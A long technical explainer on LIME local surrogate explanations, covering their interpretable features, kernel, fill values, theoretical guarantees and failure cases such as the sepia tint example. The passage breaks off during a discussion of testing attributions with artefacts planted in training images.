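# When LIME explanations miss what a model uses: the limits of local surrogates with the wrong input features

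## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?* for people who must decide whether to act on a prediction but cannot follow the computation behind it. In their opening example, a doctor uses a model that predicts flu, and LIME gives the doctor a short list of weighted symptoms. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME produces this list without access to the inside of the model. It alters the input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a small, readable model, called the surrogate, to the results.

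Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers citing the original LIME paper by January 2025. LIME is an attribution method, meaning that it scores parts of an input by their importance to a prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every such method rests on assumptions its users rarely see. LIME's assumption about which parts to score matters more than it may seem to, because the method can score only the parts that its user, or the software's default setting, picked out beforehand. These are words in a text, patches of an image, or ranges of values in a table. They don't include a photograph's tint or the order of the words in a sentence, so either can drive a prediction without getting a score of its own in the explanation.

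### A second description of the input

People can seldom follow an explanation given in terms of the numbers a model computes with. An image classifier takes three colour values for every pixel. Many text classifiers take word embeddings, which represent words as long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader individually. One model that Ribeiro and colleagues explained was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees that took the average word embedding of a whole product review as input. Nobody could use a ranking of its most important embedding coordinates, even if the ranking were accurate.

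LIME also describes the input as a set of pieces that a person recognises. Each piece is an interpretable feature, which LIME can switch on or off. The interpretable representation is the full set of pieces, together with the rule that turns an on/off pattern back into something the model accepts. The input in the model's own form is written x. Its readable form, x′, is a list of d′ ones and zeros, one for each piece. Every piece is present in the original input, so x′ is all ones.

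The two descriptions need not match. Christoph Molnar, in the *LIME* chapter of his textbook, counts this as a strength because a model may use abstract combinations of survey answers while the explanation refers to the survey questions. Sokol and Flach (2020) are warier in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*. They write that the representation "defines the question that the explanation answers", and that most users accept a default one without asking whether it suits the case.

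### From masked samples to weights

Once the representation is in place, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw an on/off pattern z′, a list of d′ ones and zeros.
2. Turn it into a masked sample z, a copy of x in which the features marked zero are off. A word can simply go. An image patch leaves a hole, and something has to cover it: the fill value, for instance grey.
3. Query the model f on z and record the output f(z). For a classifier this is the probability of the class in question.
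4. Give the sample a weight πₓ(z), which is larger the closer z is to x.
5. After N rounds, fit the surrogate g, with the patterns z′ as its inputs and the outputs f(z) as its targets.
6. Display the surrogate's largest weights as coloured words, bars or outlined patches.

The surrogate is usually linear:

g(z′) = w₀ + Σⱼ wⱼ z′ⱼ

Here w₀ is a constant, and wⱼ is the amount that the presence of feature j adds to the output according to the surrogate. LIME chooses the weights by solving

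ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

G is the family of permitted surrogates, "argmin" picks the member that makes the bracket smallest, and ξ(x) is the resulting explanation. L is the weighted squared loss, the sum over the masked samples of the squared gap between model and surrogate times the sample's weight. Ω(g) penalises complexity. In the original version, it is zero if g has at most K non-zero weights and infinite otherwise, so K is a hard limit on the explanation's length. Ribeiro and colleagues mostly set K to 10.

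Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so the original LIME method approximates. It selects K features with Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak weights to zero, then sets their weights with ordinary weighted least squares. According to its documentation, the current LIME package instead uses ridge regression by default, which shrinks all weights slightly. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that this shrinking makes virtually no difference with the usual 5,000 samples.

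The weight of a sample comes from the proximity kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance between the masked sample and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. The software computes D from the on/off patterns, using the cosine distance for text and images. Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that the weight then depends only on the share of features that are off. At the default width, their formula gives a weight of 0.87 to a sample with a quarter of its features off, 0.50 with half off and 0.14 with three quarters off. The same weight applies whichever features are off and however much turning them off changes the model's output.

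Nobody has a principled way to choose the kernel width σ. Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one explanation against σ and found that the weight changed from negative to positive as σ grew. Molnar shows the same kind of reversal for a single numerical feature and recommends trying several widths and using LIME only with great care.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the best-known relative of LIME. Like LIME, SHAP explains a prediction as a weighted sum of on/off features. Its general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, solves the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, but with a different kernel and no complexity penalty. Given the same interpretable features, it can therefore attribute a prediction only to the features that LIME can.

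### The default features for text, images and tables

Most users never design a representation. They get the one that comes with the software, and it differs by type of data.

| Data | Interpretable feature | Effect of switching it off | Choice of patterns | Default samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A distinct word | Every occurrence disappears | A random number of words, then random words | 5,000 |
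| Image | A segment | Its pixels take the segment's mean colour | A coin flip for each segment | 1,000 |
| Table | The range, or category, that holds the row's value | The value comes from another range or category | A random range or category for each column | 5,000 |

LIME represents text as a bag of words. If "good" occurs ten times in a review, LIME treats it as a single feature and removes all ten copies together. A setting in the package makes each word position a separate feature and replaces removed words with a placeholder. The documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order in some way. Nearly all classifiers now do, but the setting is still off by default.

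For images, the quickshift algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour into segments, also called superpixels. In *What does LIME really see in images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) use an example photograph with 72 segments. Because LIME masks each segment independently with probability one half, almost every sample has between a third and two thirds of its segments masked. The "local" neighbourhood therefore contains hardly any images that look much like the original. Users typically see the five segments with the largest positive weights.

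The fill value deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. Sokol and Flach took a photograph that a classifier labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83 percent and switched off every segment but one. The probability fell to 9 percent when the fill value was black, but only to 77 percent when it was the mean colour of each segment, which is LIME's default. Mean colours leave many of the edges between segments visible, so in this photograph switching the segments off evidently removed almost nothing that the classifier needed.

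LIME's procedure is most complicated for tables. It divides each numerical column into four ranges, each holding a quarter of the training data, and the interpretable feature is whether a value lies in the same range as the value in the row being explained. To create a new sample, LIME picks one of the four ranges at random for each column, then draws a number from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that range. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) explains what the resulting weight means. If a row has a value of 4 and the range runs from 2 to 7, the weight compares being between 2 and 7 with being anywhere outside, so it gives no information about the difference between 3 and 6.

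Garreau and von Luxburg point out that LIME samples each column separately, so columns that are correlated in the real data are not correlated in the samples. They also note that two rows that fall in the same range in every column get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's predictions for them differ. The neighbourhood is wide here too, since with the package's default kernel width, a sample outside the row's range in every column still has a weight of about 0.4.

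### A worked example

In this example, a classifier estimates the probability that a restaurant review is positive, and LIME explains its prediction for the review "great food slow service". The outputs below are invented. The review has four interpretable features, one per word, and the explanation may use two of them (K = 2). LIME would draw thousands of patterns, but five are enough to follow the arithmetic. The first is the review itself, with all four words on.

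| Pattern (great, food, slow, service) | Masked sample | Model's output f(z) | Weight πₓ(z) | Surrogate's output g(z′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | great food slow service | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1 | great food service | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | food slow service | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | food service | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | great slow | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

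Removing "food" and "service" barely moves the output, from 0.62 to 0.60. Removing "great" or "slow" moves it a lot, so the selection step keeps those two words. Weighted least squares on the five rows then gives

g(z′) = 0.52 + 0.43 · great − 0.35 · slow

where each word stands for 1 if it is present and 0 if it is not. The user sees the review with "great" in green, at +0.43, and "slow" in red, at −0.35. The constant 0.52 usually stays out of the picture. The last column of the table holds the surrogate's own outputs, which miss the model's by 0.03 or so at worst. The largest miss is on "food service", where the low weight makes an error cheap.

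### What a good fit leaves open

Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to be locally faithful, meaning that it must match how the model behaves near the input but not necessarily elsewhere. O'Reilly's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)* notes that the symptoms highlighted for the flu patient may describe the model well for similar patients but not for all patients. In practice, local fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the model on the weighted masked samples. The usual measure is R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the surrogate does no better than a constant equal to the average output. The package returns R² with every explanation, and in the worked example it is 0.99.

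The R² measures how well the surrogate matches the model on the masked samples, not whether the interpretable features express the decision-relevant signal, the property of the input whose change alone changes the model's output. Suppose the restaurant classifier also subtracts 0.10 from its estimate whenever a review is in capital letters, and this review is in capitals. Every masked sample is then in capitals too, so all five outputs drop by 0.10. The constant drops from 0.52 to 0.42, but the two word weights and the R² don't change. The capitals are a missing signal, one that no interpretable feature or weighted sum of those features expresses. Ribeiro and colleagues knew of such cases and gave the example of a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro".

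"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tests faithfulness with sparse logistic regressions and decision trees trained to use at most ten words for any review. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those words, a good result. But the models took bags of words as input, so LIME's interpretable features were the same features the models used. The test measured whether LIME picks the right features when all of them are available, so it could not have caught an explanation that failed because a feature the model used was missing.

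Knab and colleagues, in their classification of LIME's known problems, list inadequate features as one cause of low fidelity. Inadequate features can lower fidelity, but they don't always. The explanation of the review in capitals has excellent fidelity even though its features are inadequate, so it makes sense to assess the two separately.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from an explanation even when the surrogate fits and the features are the right ones. The weight of −0.35 for "slow" came from deleting one word from one four-word review, so it is no evidence of how the classifier would score a review that praises slow-cooked lamb. Someone who sees the weight might still expect the classifier to mark that review down. Only an experiment with people can show what they infer, and Ribeiro and colleagues ran an early one with a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies.

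## What a linear surrogate can and cannot express

Ribeiro and colleagues used the sepia classifier to illustrate one of two weaknesses in their method. The other is that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no sparse linear surrogate matches it. A low R² can reveal this poor fit, but because of how LIME collects its data, a high R² doesn't rule out a missing signal.

### Only the masked samples count

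LIME queries the model f only on masked samples. If h is the rule that turns an on/off pattern into a masked sample, the whole explanation depends on the function

F(z′) = f(h(z′))

which gives the model's output for each pattern. A four-word review has 16 patterns. A photograph with 72 segments has about 5 × 10²¹, of which LIME draws 1,000 by default. But even the full set of patterns would leave out many inputs that matter. None of the 16 versions of "great food slow service" has the words in a different order or in capitals, and no masked copy of a sepia photograph shows the same scene in full colour.

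Two models that agree on every masked sample have the same F, so LIME gives them the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, however much they differ on other inputs. Taking more samples, changing the kernel or using a better surrogate would not distinguish them, because the explanation would still depend only on values of F.

This limits what anyone can infer from an explanation. Two models with the same F get the same explanation, even if one responds to tint outside the masked samples and the other ignores it. Suppose a user wants to know whether changing only the tint would change the output. If she answers "yes" with probability q after seeing the explanation, she is right about the first model with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if she ignored the explanation and tossed a biased coin.

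The argument assumes only that both models are possible, which is a safe assumption for neural networks because they are so flexible. How often trained networks respond to such signals is an empirical question, which researchers have studied by planting blur and colour shifts in training data.

### The fit as a projection

A linear surrogate captures only part of F. To say exactly which part, we need a way to multiply two functions of the pattern, using the sample weights from the regression:

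⟨u, v⟩ = Σ πₓ(z) · u(z′) · v(z′)

The sum runs over the masked samples, and two functions are orthogonal if it comes to zero. A function r is orthogonal to the interpretable features, and to the surrogate's constant, if

Σ πₓ(z) · r(z′) = 0, and Σ πₓ(z) · r(z′) · z′ⱼ = 0 for every feature j.

The weighted average of r is zero over all the masked samples, and also over just the samples in which feature j is on, for every feature j. Knowing whether a single feature is on therefore gives no information about the average value of r.

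Weighted least squares splits F into two parts, F = g* + r, where g* is the best linear surrogate and r is orthogonal to the interpretable features. The geometry is that of dropping a perpendicular from a point to a plane. The linear surrogates make up the plane, g* is the place in it that lies closest to F, and r is the perpendicular. For any linear surrogate g, Pythagoras's theorem then gives

Σ πₓ(z) · (F − g)² = Σ πₓ(z) · (g* − g)² + Σ πₓ(z) · r²

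The last term is the same for every g, so r does not affect which surrogate LIME picks. This is also true when LIME limits the number of features or penalises large weights, since both depend on g alone. The only effect of r is on the R², which falls as r grows.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) gives a related result for sums in which each feature has its own curve instead of a single weight. When the features are independent, the best such sum keeps the model's average output and the separate effect of each feature but loses all interactions between features.

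Curves would add nothing to LIME's linear surrogate, because each feature is either on or off and a straight line passes through any two points. So whatever the best linear surrogate misses within F must be an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on whether another is on.

The surrogate discussed so far can use every feature. If the explanation must be short, LIME must drop some, and *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) notes that LIME's Lasso selection gives no guarantee about which features it keeps. A feature can therefore be missing from an explanation even though the full surrogate would have given it a sizeable weight.

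### A tint credited to the sky

This constructed example is based on the remark about sepia in the original LIME paper. A classifier's "retro" score is the share of a photograph's pixels that are sepia, meaning that their red, green and blue values are in certain fixed proportions. The photograph in this example is entirely sepia, so it scores 1. LIME divides it into five segments.

| Segment | Share of the image | Weight, mean-colour fill | Weight, grey fill | Weight, grey fill, cut-off at one half |
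|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 40% | 0 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| House | 25% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Road | 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Car | 10% | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Lamp post | 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| R² | | undefined | 1 | 0.71 |

With mean-colour fill, LIME's default, every masked sample is still sepia all over and still scores 1, because the mean of several sepia pixels has the same colour proportions as the pixels. F is therefore constant, so all the weights are zero and R² is undefined. The zero weights at least give the user a reason to be suspicious of the explanation.

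Grey fill is worse in this respect. Grey isn't sepia, so masking the sky removes 40 percent of the sepia pixels and lowers the score by 0.40. The score is now exactly the sum of the five features weighted by their areas, so R² is 1. LIME outlines the sky as the most important patch, and a user will naturally conclude that the classifier relies on the sky. But if we replaced the sky with a sepia brick wall, the score would stay at 1, and if we restored the original colours, it would drop to 0. The classifier relies on the tint, which the explanation omits despite its perfect local fidelity.

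A second classifier ignores colour and adds 0.40 to its score for a sky, 0.25 for a house, 0.20 for a road, 0.10 for a car and 0.05 for a lamp post. It gives every grey-filled sample the same score as the sepia classifier, so LIME gives the two the same explanation. But a sepia photograph of a bowl of fruit scores 1 with the sepia classifier and 0 with the second.

The weights are correct, and covering the sky with grey does lower the score by 0.40. It is a mistake, though, to infer from "this patch matters" that "what this patch shows matters", and the R² cannot reveal that mistake. Practitioners do read more into the R². For example, *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), a study of models for energy use, takes a high local R² to mean that LIME's weights represent the model's local behaviour well. That is right if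 "local behaviour" means the output on the masked samples, but those samples never include a change of tint, even a small one.

The last column of the table is for a classifier with a cut-off, which outputs 1 if more than half the pixels are sepia and 0 otherwise, with all 32 patterns weighted equally. The sky's share of the credit grows, and the R² drops to 0.71 because the effect of one patch now depends on how many others are sepia. A user who notices the drop might try a more flexible surrogate. Researchers working on LIME have mostly concentrated on the choice of surrogate, according to *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026). A decision tree with enough branches would reproduce all 32 outputs and bring the R² back to 1, but its branches would still test only whether the sky, the house and the other patches are present, so the explanation would still omit the tint.

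### Two words that cancel out

In the second constructed example, each interpretable feature is adequate on its own, but the surrogate fails to combine them correctly. A crude classifier marks a review as negative (output 1) if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "bad". The review "not bad" contains both, so the output is 0. The table compares the classifier with three linear surrogates, which differ only in how much weight the regression gives to samples with words removed.

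| | Model | Equal weights | Weight halves per removed word | Weight falls to a tenth per removed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for "not bad" | 0 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Output for "bad" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Output for "not" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Output with both words removed | 0 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 1.65 |
| Coefficient of each word | | 0 | −0.33 | −0.82 |
| R² | | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

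With equal weights, the surrogate gives both words a coefficient of zero, although removing either of them would reverse the prediction. The model's outputs differ from their average of 0.5 by −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. These differences add up to zero over all four samples, over the two that contain "not", and over the two that contain "bad", so all the variation in the output is orthogonal to the features.

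If each removed word halves the weight, the four samples have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The differences no longer cancel, so part of the interaction appears in the coefficients, which are now −1/3 each. The negative sign correctly indicates that removing one word raises the output, but the magnitude is too small, because the true rise is 1. Adding the two effects gives a badly wrong result for the review with both words removed, where the surrogate gives 0.89 and the model gives 0.

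A narrower kernel brings the surrogate closer to the effect of removing one word. R² rises to 0.80, but the prediction for removing two words rises to 1.65, which is not a possible output. R² can improve while this prediction gets worse because the sample with two words removed now has almost no weight in the regression.

Unlike the tint, this signal is easy to recover by changing the surrogate. Adding a third term that is 1 only when both words are present makes the fit exact, with coefficients of 1 for "not", 1 for "bad" and −2 for the pair. Knab and colleagues list a variant of LIME that fits a quadratic surrogate, which can include such terms, and another that fits splines (curves made of several pieces). But an image with 72 segments has 2,556 pairs, more than the default number of samples, and a user could hardly read that many coefficients.

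*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead. Its theorems show that linear attributions can fail even on very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The paper also proves a positive result for grouped attributions, but the groups have to suit the signal. If LIME could only switch "not" and "bad" on or off together, the output would be 0 either way, so the group would get a weight of zero.

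### When the segment or the fill value hides the signal

The tint has no feature of its own, whereas "not" and "bad" each have one but the signal lies in their interaction. Even when a signal lies inside an interpretable feature, a coarse segment can hide it by lumping it together with other things, or the fill value can hide it by leaving it in place when the segment is off.

Garreau and Mardaoui derived what LIME's weights for images converge to as the number of samples grows. They assumed that the model's output is bounded and that the regression has no penalty and no feature selection. With a very wide kernel, the weight of segment j is simply the model's average output when the segment is on minus its average output when the segment is off. For a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a coefficient and adds up the results, the formula holds for any kernel width:

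weight of segment j = Σ (coefficient of pixel u) × (value of pixel u − fill value of pixel u)

where the sum runs over the pixels u in the segment.

The formula shows how a coarse segment can lose a signal. Suppose one segment contains a car's number plate, which raises the score by 0.3, and its headlights, which lower it by 0.3. The two contributions cancel, so the segment's weight is zero. Separate segments for the plate and the headlights would have had weights of +0.3 and −0.3. The cancellation does not lower the R², because masking the whole segment leaves the output unchanged.

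*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four segmentation algorithms on biological images and found that the parts LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm. Explanations made with Quickshift, LIME's default, agreed least with the areas that people had marked, and those made with Compact-Watershed agreed most. Matching people's markings doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model, which may have used something else. The variation is still troubling, because the choice of segments alone was enough to change the explanation.

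If a linear model has the same coefficient for every pixel of the sky, the sky affects the score only through its average brightness. With mean-colour fill, which is LIME's default, the same formula gives the sky a weight equal to that coefficient times the sum of the pixels' deviations from their own mean. That sum is always zero, so the sky gets zero weight however strongly the model responds to its brightness. The same holds for any linear model that uses only a segment's average colour, and the result is an empty explanation, as in the sepia example.

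Other fill values can also make LIME miss important segments. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME with black fill on a handwritten digit and a linear model whose largest coefficients were in the lower right corner. The pixels there were already black, so masking them changed nothing and the segment got a weight of zero. They note more generally that an important segment may get almost no weight if it looks much like its fill.

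Mean-colour fill is the most serious case because its colour depends on the segment it hides. When Sokol and Flach covered nearly all of the Eskimo dog photograph with mean colours, the prediction barely moved. They tested this more widely on 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, dividing each image into 5 to 40 segments. They hid growing numbers of segments with six fixed colours, with random colours or with the segments' mean colours, and recorded how far the probability of the top class moved. Mean colours moved it least. The fixed and random colours had similar effects, and the gap between them and the mean colours widened as the segments became smaller, since a small patch tends to be close to a single colour already.

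Smaller segments keep separate signals apart, but with the default fill they also make any signal harder to remove. Filling with a fixed colour avoids this problem, but it requires assuming that the model doesn't associate that colour with any class. Grey, for example, would be a bad choice for a model that detects fog.

Garreau and Mardaoui also proved that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, again for many samples and no penalty. Suppose that half of a classifier's score comes from the tint and half from a car, and that mean-colour fill hides the car but keeps the tint. The tint contributes nothing to the explanation, which is therefore the car detector's explanation with its coefficients halved. This is more dangerous than an empty explanation because the user sees a sensible highlighted car and a good fit, and nothing looks wrong.

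Of the four causes, only an interaction lowers the R² by itself. Even then, a low R² doesn't prove that LIME has picked the wrong segments. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a shape detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels in a given shape are bright and 0 otherwise. With black fill and a shape inside a single segment, LIME correctly gives that segment a weight of 1 and all others 0. If the shape extends over p segments and the kernel is wide, each of those segments gets a weight of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹ and the rest get about 0. For a shape in four segments, the weights are about 0.125 and the R² is 4/15, or about 0.27, even though LIME has found the right segments. The sepia explanation with grey fill had a perfect fit but pointed to the sky.

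For all these formulas, the number of samples needed for Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee grows with the seventh power of the number of segments and also contains the factor e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, that factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so the guarantee does not cover 1,000 samples. In their experiments on handwritten digits, though, 1,000 samples were enough to bring LIME's weights close to the predicted values.

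### Guarantees for tables and the effect of the kernel

The earliest theorem about LIME, in *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), concerns tabular data. It assumes a linear model, samples from the same normal distribution in every column, no penalty, and a kernel that depends on the distance between the actual values. Under these conditions, with many samples, each feature's weight is proportional to the model's slope in that column. This is reassuring because features that the model doesn't use have zero slope and therefore get zero weight.

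The factor of proportionality can differ between features, and the kernel width alone can make it zero for a feature that contributes as much as any other. In one experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂, and the table had eight other columns that the model did not use. With a kernel width of 1, LIME's weights for x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both. With a width of 0.53, the weight for x₂ disappeared. LIME compares samples inside the row's range of values with samples outside it, and at this width both groups have the same weighted average of x₂.

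In the package's version, the kernel depends on the on/off patterns. Garreau and von Luxburg proved in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the kernel width in this version can't cancel a feature of a linear model, although the number of value ranges can. The exact disappearance at 0.53 therefore comes from the earlier, simplified version. For non-linear models, the sign of a weight can still change with the kernel width under the default settings.

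*Explaining the Explainer* also shows that even for a linear model, the surrogate's output for the row being explained generally differs from the model's, and taking more samples doesn't shrink the difference. The representation again causes this error, because all rows whose values fall in the same ranges share one surrogate. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest treating the size of the error as a hint about how reliable the explanation is.

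Their later analysis extends the result about unused features beyond linear models. If a bounded model ignores a column, that column's weight tends to zero as the number of samples grows, provided the regression has no penalty. To check this, they trained a non-linear model on wine data without the last six columns, then gave LIME the full table. The weights of those six columns were zero apart from sampling noise. They also proved that two models whose outputs are close everywhere have similar explanations.

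These guarantees mean that, with enough samples, LIME for tables won't give weight to a column that the model doesn't use. But a weight of zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature, as the "not bad" example shows, and similar explanations don't show that two models are similar. The sepia classifier does use the pixels of the sky, so no theorem about unused inputs could have kept the sky out of its explanation.

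Narrowing the kernel can make an explanation worse, even though almost any smooth model looks linear from close enough. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a random forest trained on wine data, explained without binning the numerical columns. At the default kernel width of 0.75 the explanation looked normal, but at 0.1 all the feature weights were zero. Nearly all the sample weight had fallen on the original row, and a regression with effectively one data point can only fit a constant. An extremely wide kernel of 100 avoided the collapse but changed the order of the features. The paper plots R² against kernel width for two rows, and R² never exceeds 0.6 for either.

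S-LIME, a modified version of LIME by Gaudel and colleagues, draws its samples close to the input from the start. In an image, a segment can be partly on, meaning blended with black. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the weights tend to the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each segment begins to fade. This holds only if the model's output changes smoothly and the number of features isn't capped. Gaudel and colleagues note that the method can't be used for text, because a word can't be partly present, and that it returns zeros for random forests in very small neighbourhoods, because their output is flat between jumps.

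S-LIME fixes the collapse at small widths, but it keeps the same interpretable features. A sepia segment that fades towards black keeps its colour proportions until it is completely black, so the sepia classifier's score would stay at 1 throughout, and S-LIME's weights would all be zero.

### Do the impossibility theorems cover LIME?

The best-known negative result about attribution methods is in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It concerns whether a user can tell from an attribution how the model responds to small changes in one feature. For example, the user might want to know whether the output goes up or down with a loan applicant's income, or whether it depends at all on a watermark in an X-ray.

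Their theorem applies to methods with two properties. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output for the input minus the model's average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear, in their sense, if it gives a sum of one-feature functions the same scores it would give those functions separately. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a path from a baseline to the input.

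The other assumptions are mild. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, the baseline must include values outside that neighbourhood, and the class of possible models must include certain piecewise linear functions, as the class of ordinary neural networks does. Under these assumptions, a user who relies only on the scores can't be sure of doing better than random guessing. More precisely, for any two ways the output might respond to the feature near the input, the guaranteed probabilities of recognising each one add up to at most 1.

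The proof changes the model far from the input. Because completeness ties the scores to the baseline, such changes can give a feature any desired score, whatever the model's local behaviour. A function that rises near the input can therefore have the same attributions as one that falls there. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result because their Shapley values, the scores that SHAP computes, were near zero. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the scores alone.

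LIME falls outside the theorem because it isn't complete. In the "not bad" example with halving weights, the two coefficients add up to −2/3, but completeness requires 0 because the model outputs 0 for both the full review and the empty one. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME isn't complete for tables either, since it gives the same explanation for all rows in the same ranges, and that explanation can't add up to the right output for each row. On/off features also don't fit the theorem's assumption that values are continuous. Sarpong and Commey note that Kernel SHAP's weights equal the Shapley values if the regression has no penalty, whereas LIME's kernel doesn't satisfy the axioms behind those values.

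Scores that satisfy completeness can still miss the interaction in "not bad." The Shapley value of each word is its average effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. Adding a word first raises the output by 1, and adding it second lowers it by 1, so both words score zero. The scores add up to the total change in output, as completeness requires, because that change is also zero.

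The theorem does not cover LIME, but this makes little difference, because two models with the same F have the same LIME explanation. That is enough for the coin-tossing result, without any assumption about completeness or a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a feature's score may be uninformative about small changes to that feature, whereas the argument from masked samples applies to any change that LIME never makes, including changes to properties that have no score.

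Garreau and Mardaoui's work links LIME more loosely to the methods that the theorem does cover. For linear models, LIME's weight for a segment equals the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels, with the fill as the baseline. For three large image classifiers, the overlap between the two methods' top five segments (the number shared divided by the number chosen by either method) was between 0.35 and 0.43, compared with about 0.05 by chance. This similarity between explanations doesn't prove that the methods share every weakness.

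Both impossibility arguments concern the worst case, so attributions might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight data sets of tables and images, with ten neural networks for each. They changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the change in output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing. On the simpler tables, LIME and two gradient-based methods could do better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but this result has little bearing on normal uses of LIME, because the test used single pixels as features instead of segments.

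## Experiments with planted signals

The mathematics shows that LIME can miss a signal, but not how often this happens with trained networks. To measure that, researchers have to know what a network relies on. Nobody knows this for a network trained on ordinary photographs, which may rely on shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Researchers therefore plant a signal by adding an artefact, such as a watermark, to the training data. They make sure that the network depends on it, then check whether the explanation highlights it.

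Some ways to judge an explanation take less work than planting a signal, but Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) explain in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* how they can mislead. One is to compare the explanation with what an expert would look at, which fails if the network reaches the doctor's diagnosis by using a date stamp. Another common test hides the features with the highest scores and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a network outputs 1 if either of two cues is present. If both are present, hiding one doesn't change the output, so a cue that the network uses looks useless. Retraining the network without a feature has a similar flaw, because the new network may do just as well with a different feature.

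### Tests in which LIME had the right features

Ribeiro and colleagues avoided the problem in their recall test by explaining models that people can read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on 1,600 reviews of books or of DVDs. For each of 400 further reviews, they measured what share of the words behind the prediction appeared in a ten-word explanation. LIME recovered more than 90 percent of these words. A greedy method, which repeatedly removes the word that contributes most, did much worse on the trees, because removing one word at a time often leaves a tree's output unchanged. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect effects that single removals miss.

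This score measures only whether an explanation leaves out words that the model used. If a prediction depends on four words, a ten-word explanation can include those four and six that the model never used without affecting the score.

In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test with planted signals by adding ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10 percent of the examples of one class and 20 percent of the other, so it helped to predict the class. In the test data, it appeared in 10 percent of both classes and no longer helped. They then trained pairs of random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but differed in accuracy by at least 5 percent on the test data. A simulated user read some explanations from each forest, distrusted every artificial feature they contained, and chose the forest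 with fewer untrustworthy predictions. This user picked the better forest more often with LIME's explanations than with the greedy method's.

In both tests, every signal that a model could use was also an interpretable feature, so neither test provides evidence about signals missing from those features. Researchers turned to images to study missing signals, using networks that take pixels as input while LIME scores segments.

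### Forcing a network to use an artefact

A network may not use a watermark added to every photograph of one bird species, because it may recognise the bird instead. Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier data set of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. A network trained on those images could do well from either the background or the animal alone, but the researchers who made the data set had assumed that a correct explanation would mark only the background.

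Zhou and colleagues solve this with label reassignment. For a task with two classes, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other label. Nothing in the original photograph can then predict the new label with an expected accuracy above

p* = max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.8 the limit is 80 percent, and at r = 0.5 it is 50 percent, the same as guessing.

Suppose the task is to tell common terns from Forster's terns and r is 0.5. After reassignment, about half the photographs labelled "common tern" show the other species, so recognising the bird doesn't help predict the label. The researchers then add an artefact to only the photographs with the new label "common tern". Any network that does much better than 50 percent must be using the artefact. The probability that a guessing network would classify at least 190 of 200 test photographs correctly is only about 10⁻⁴⁴.

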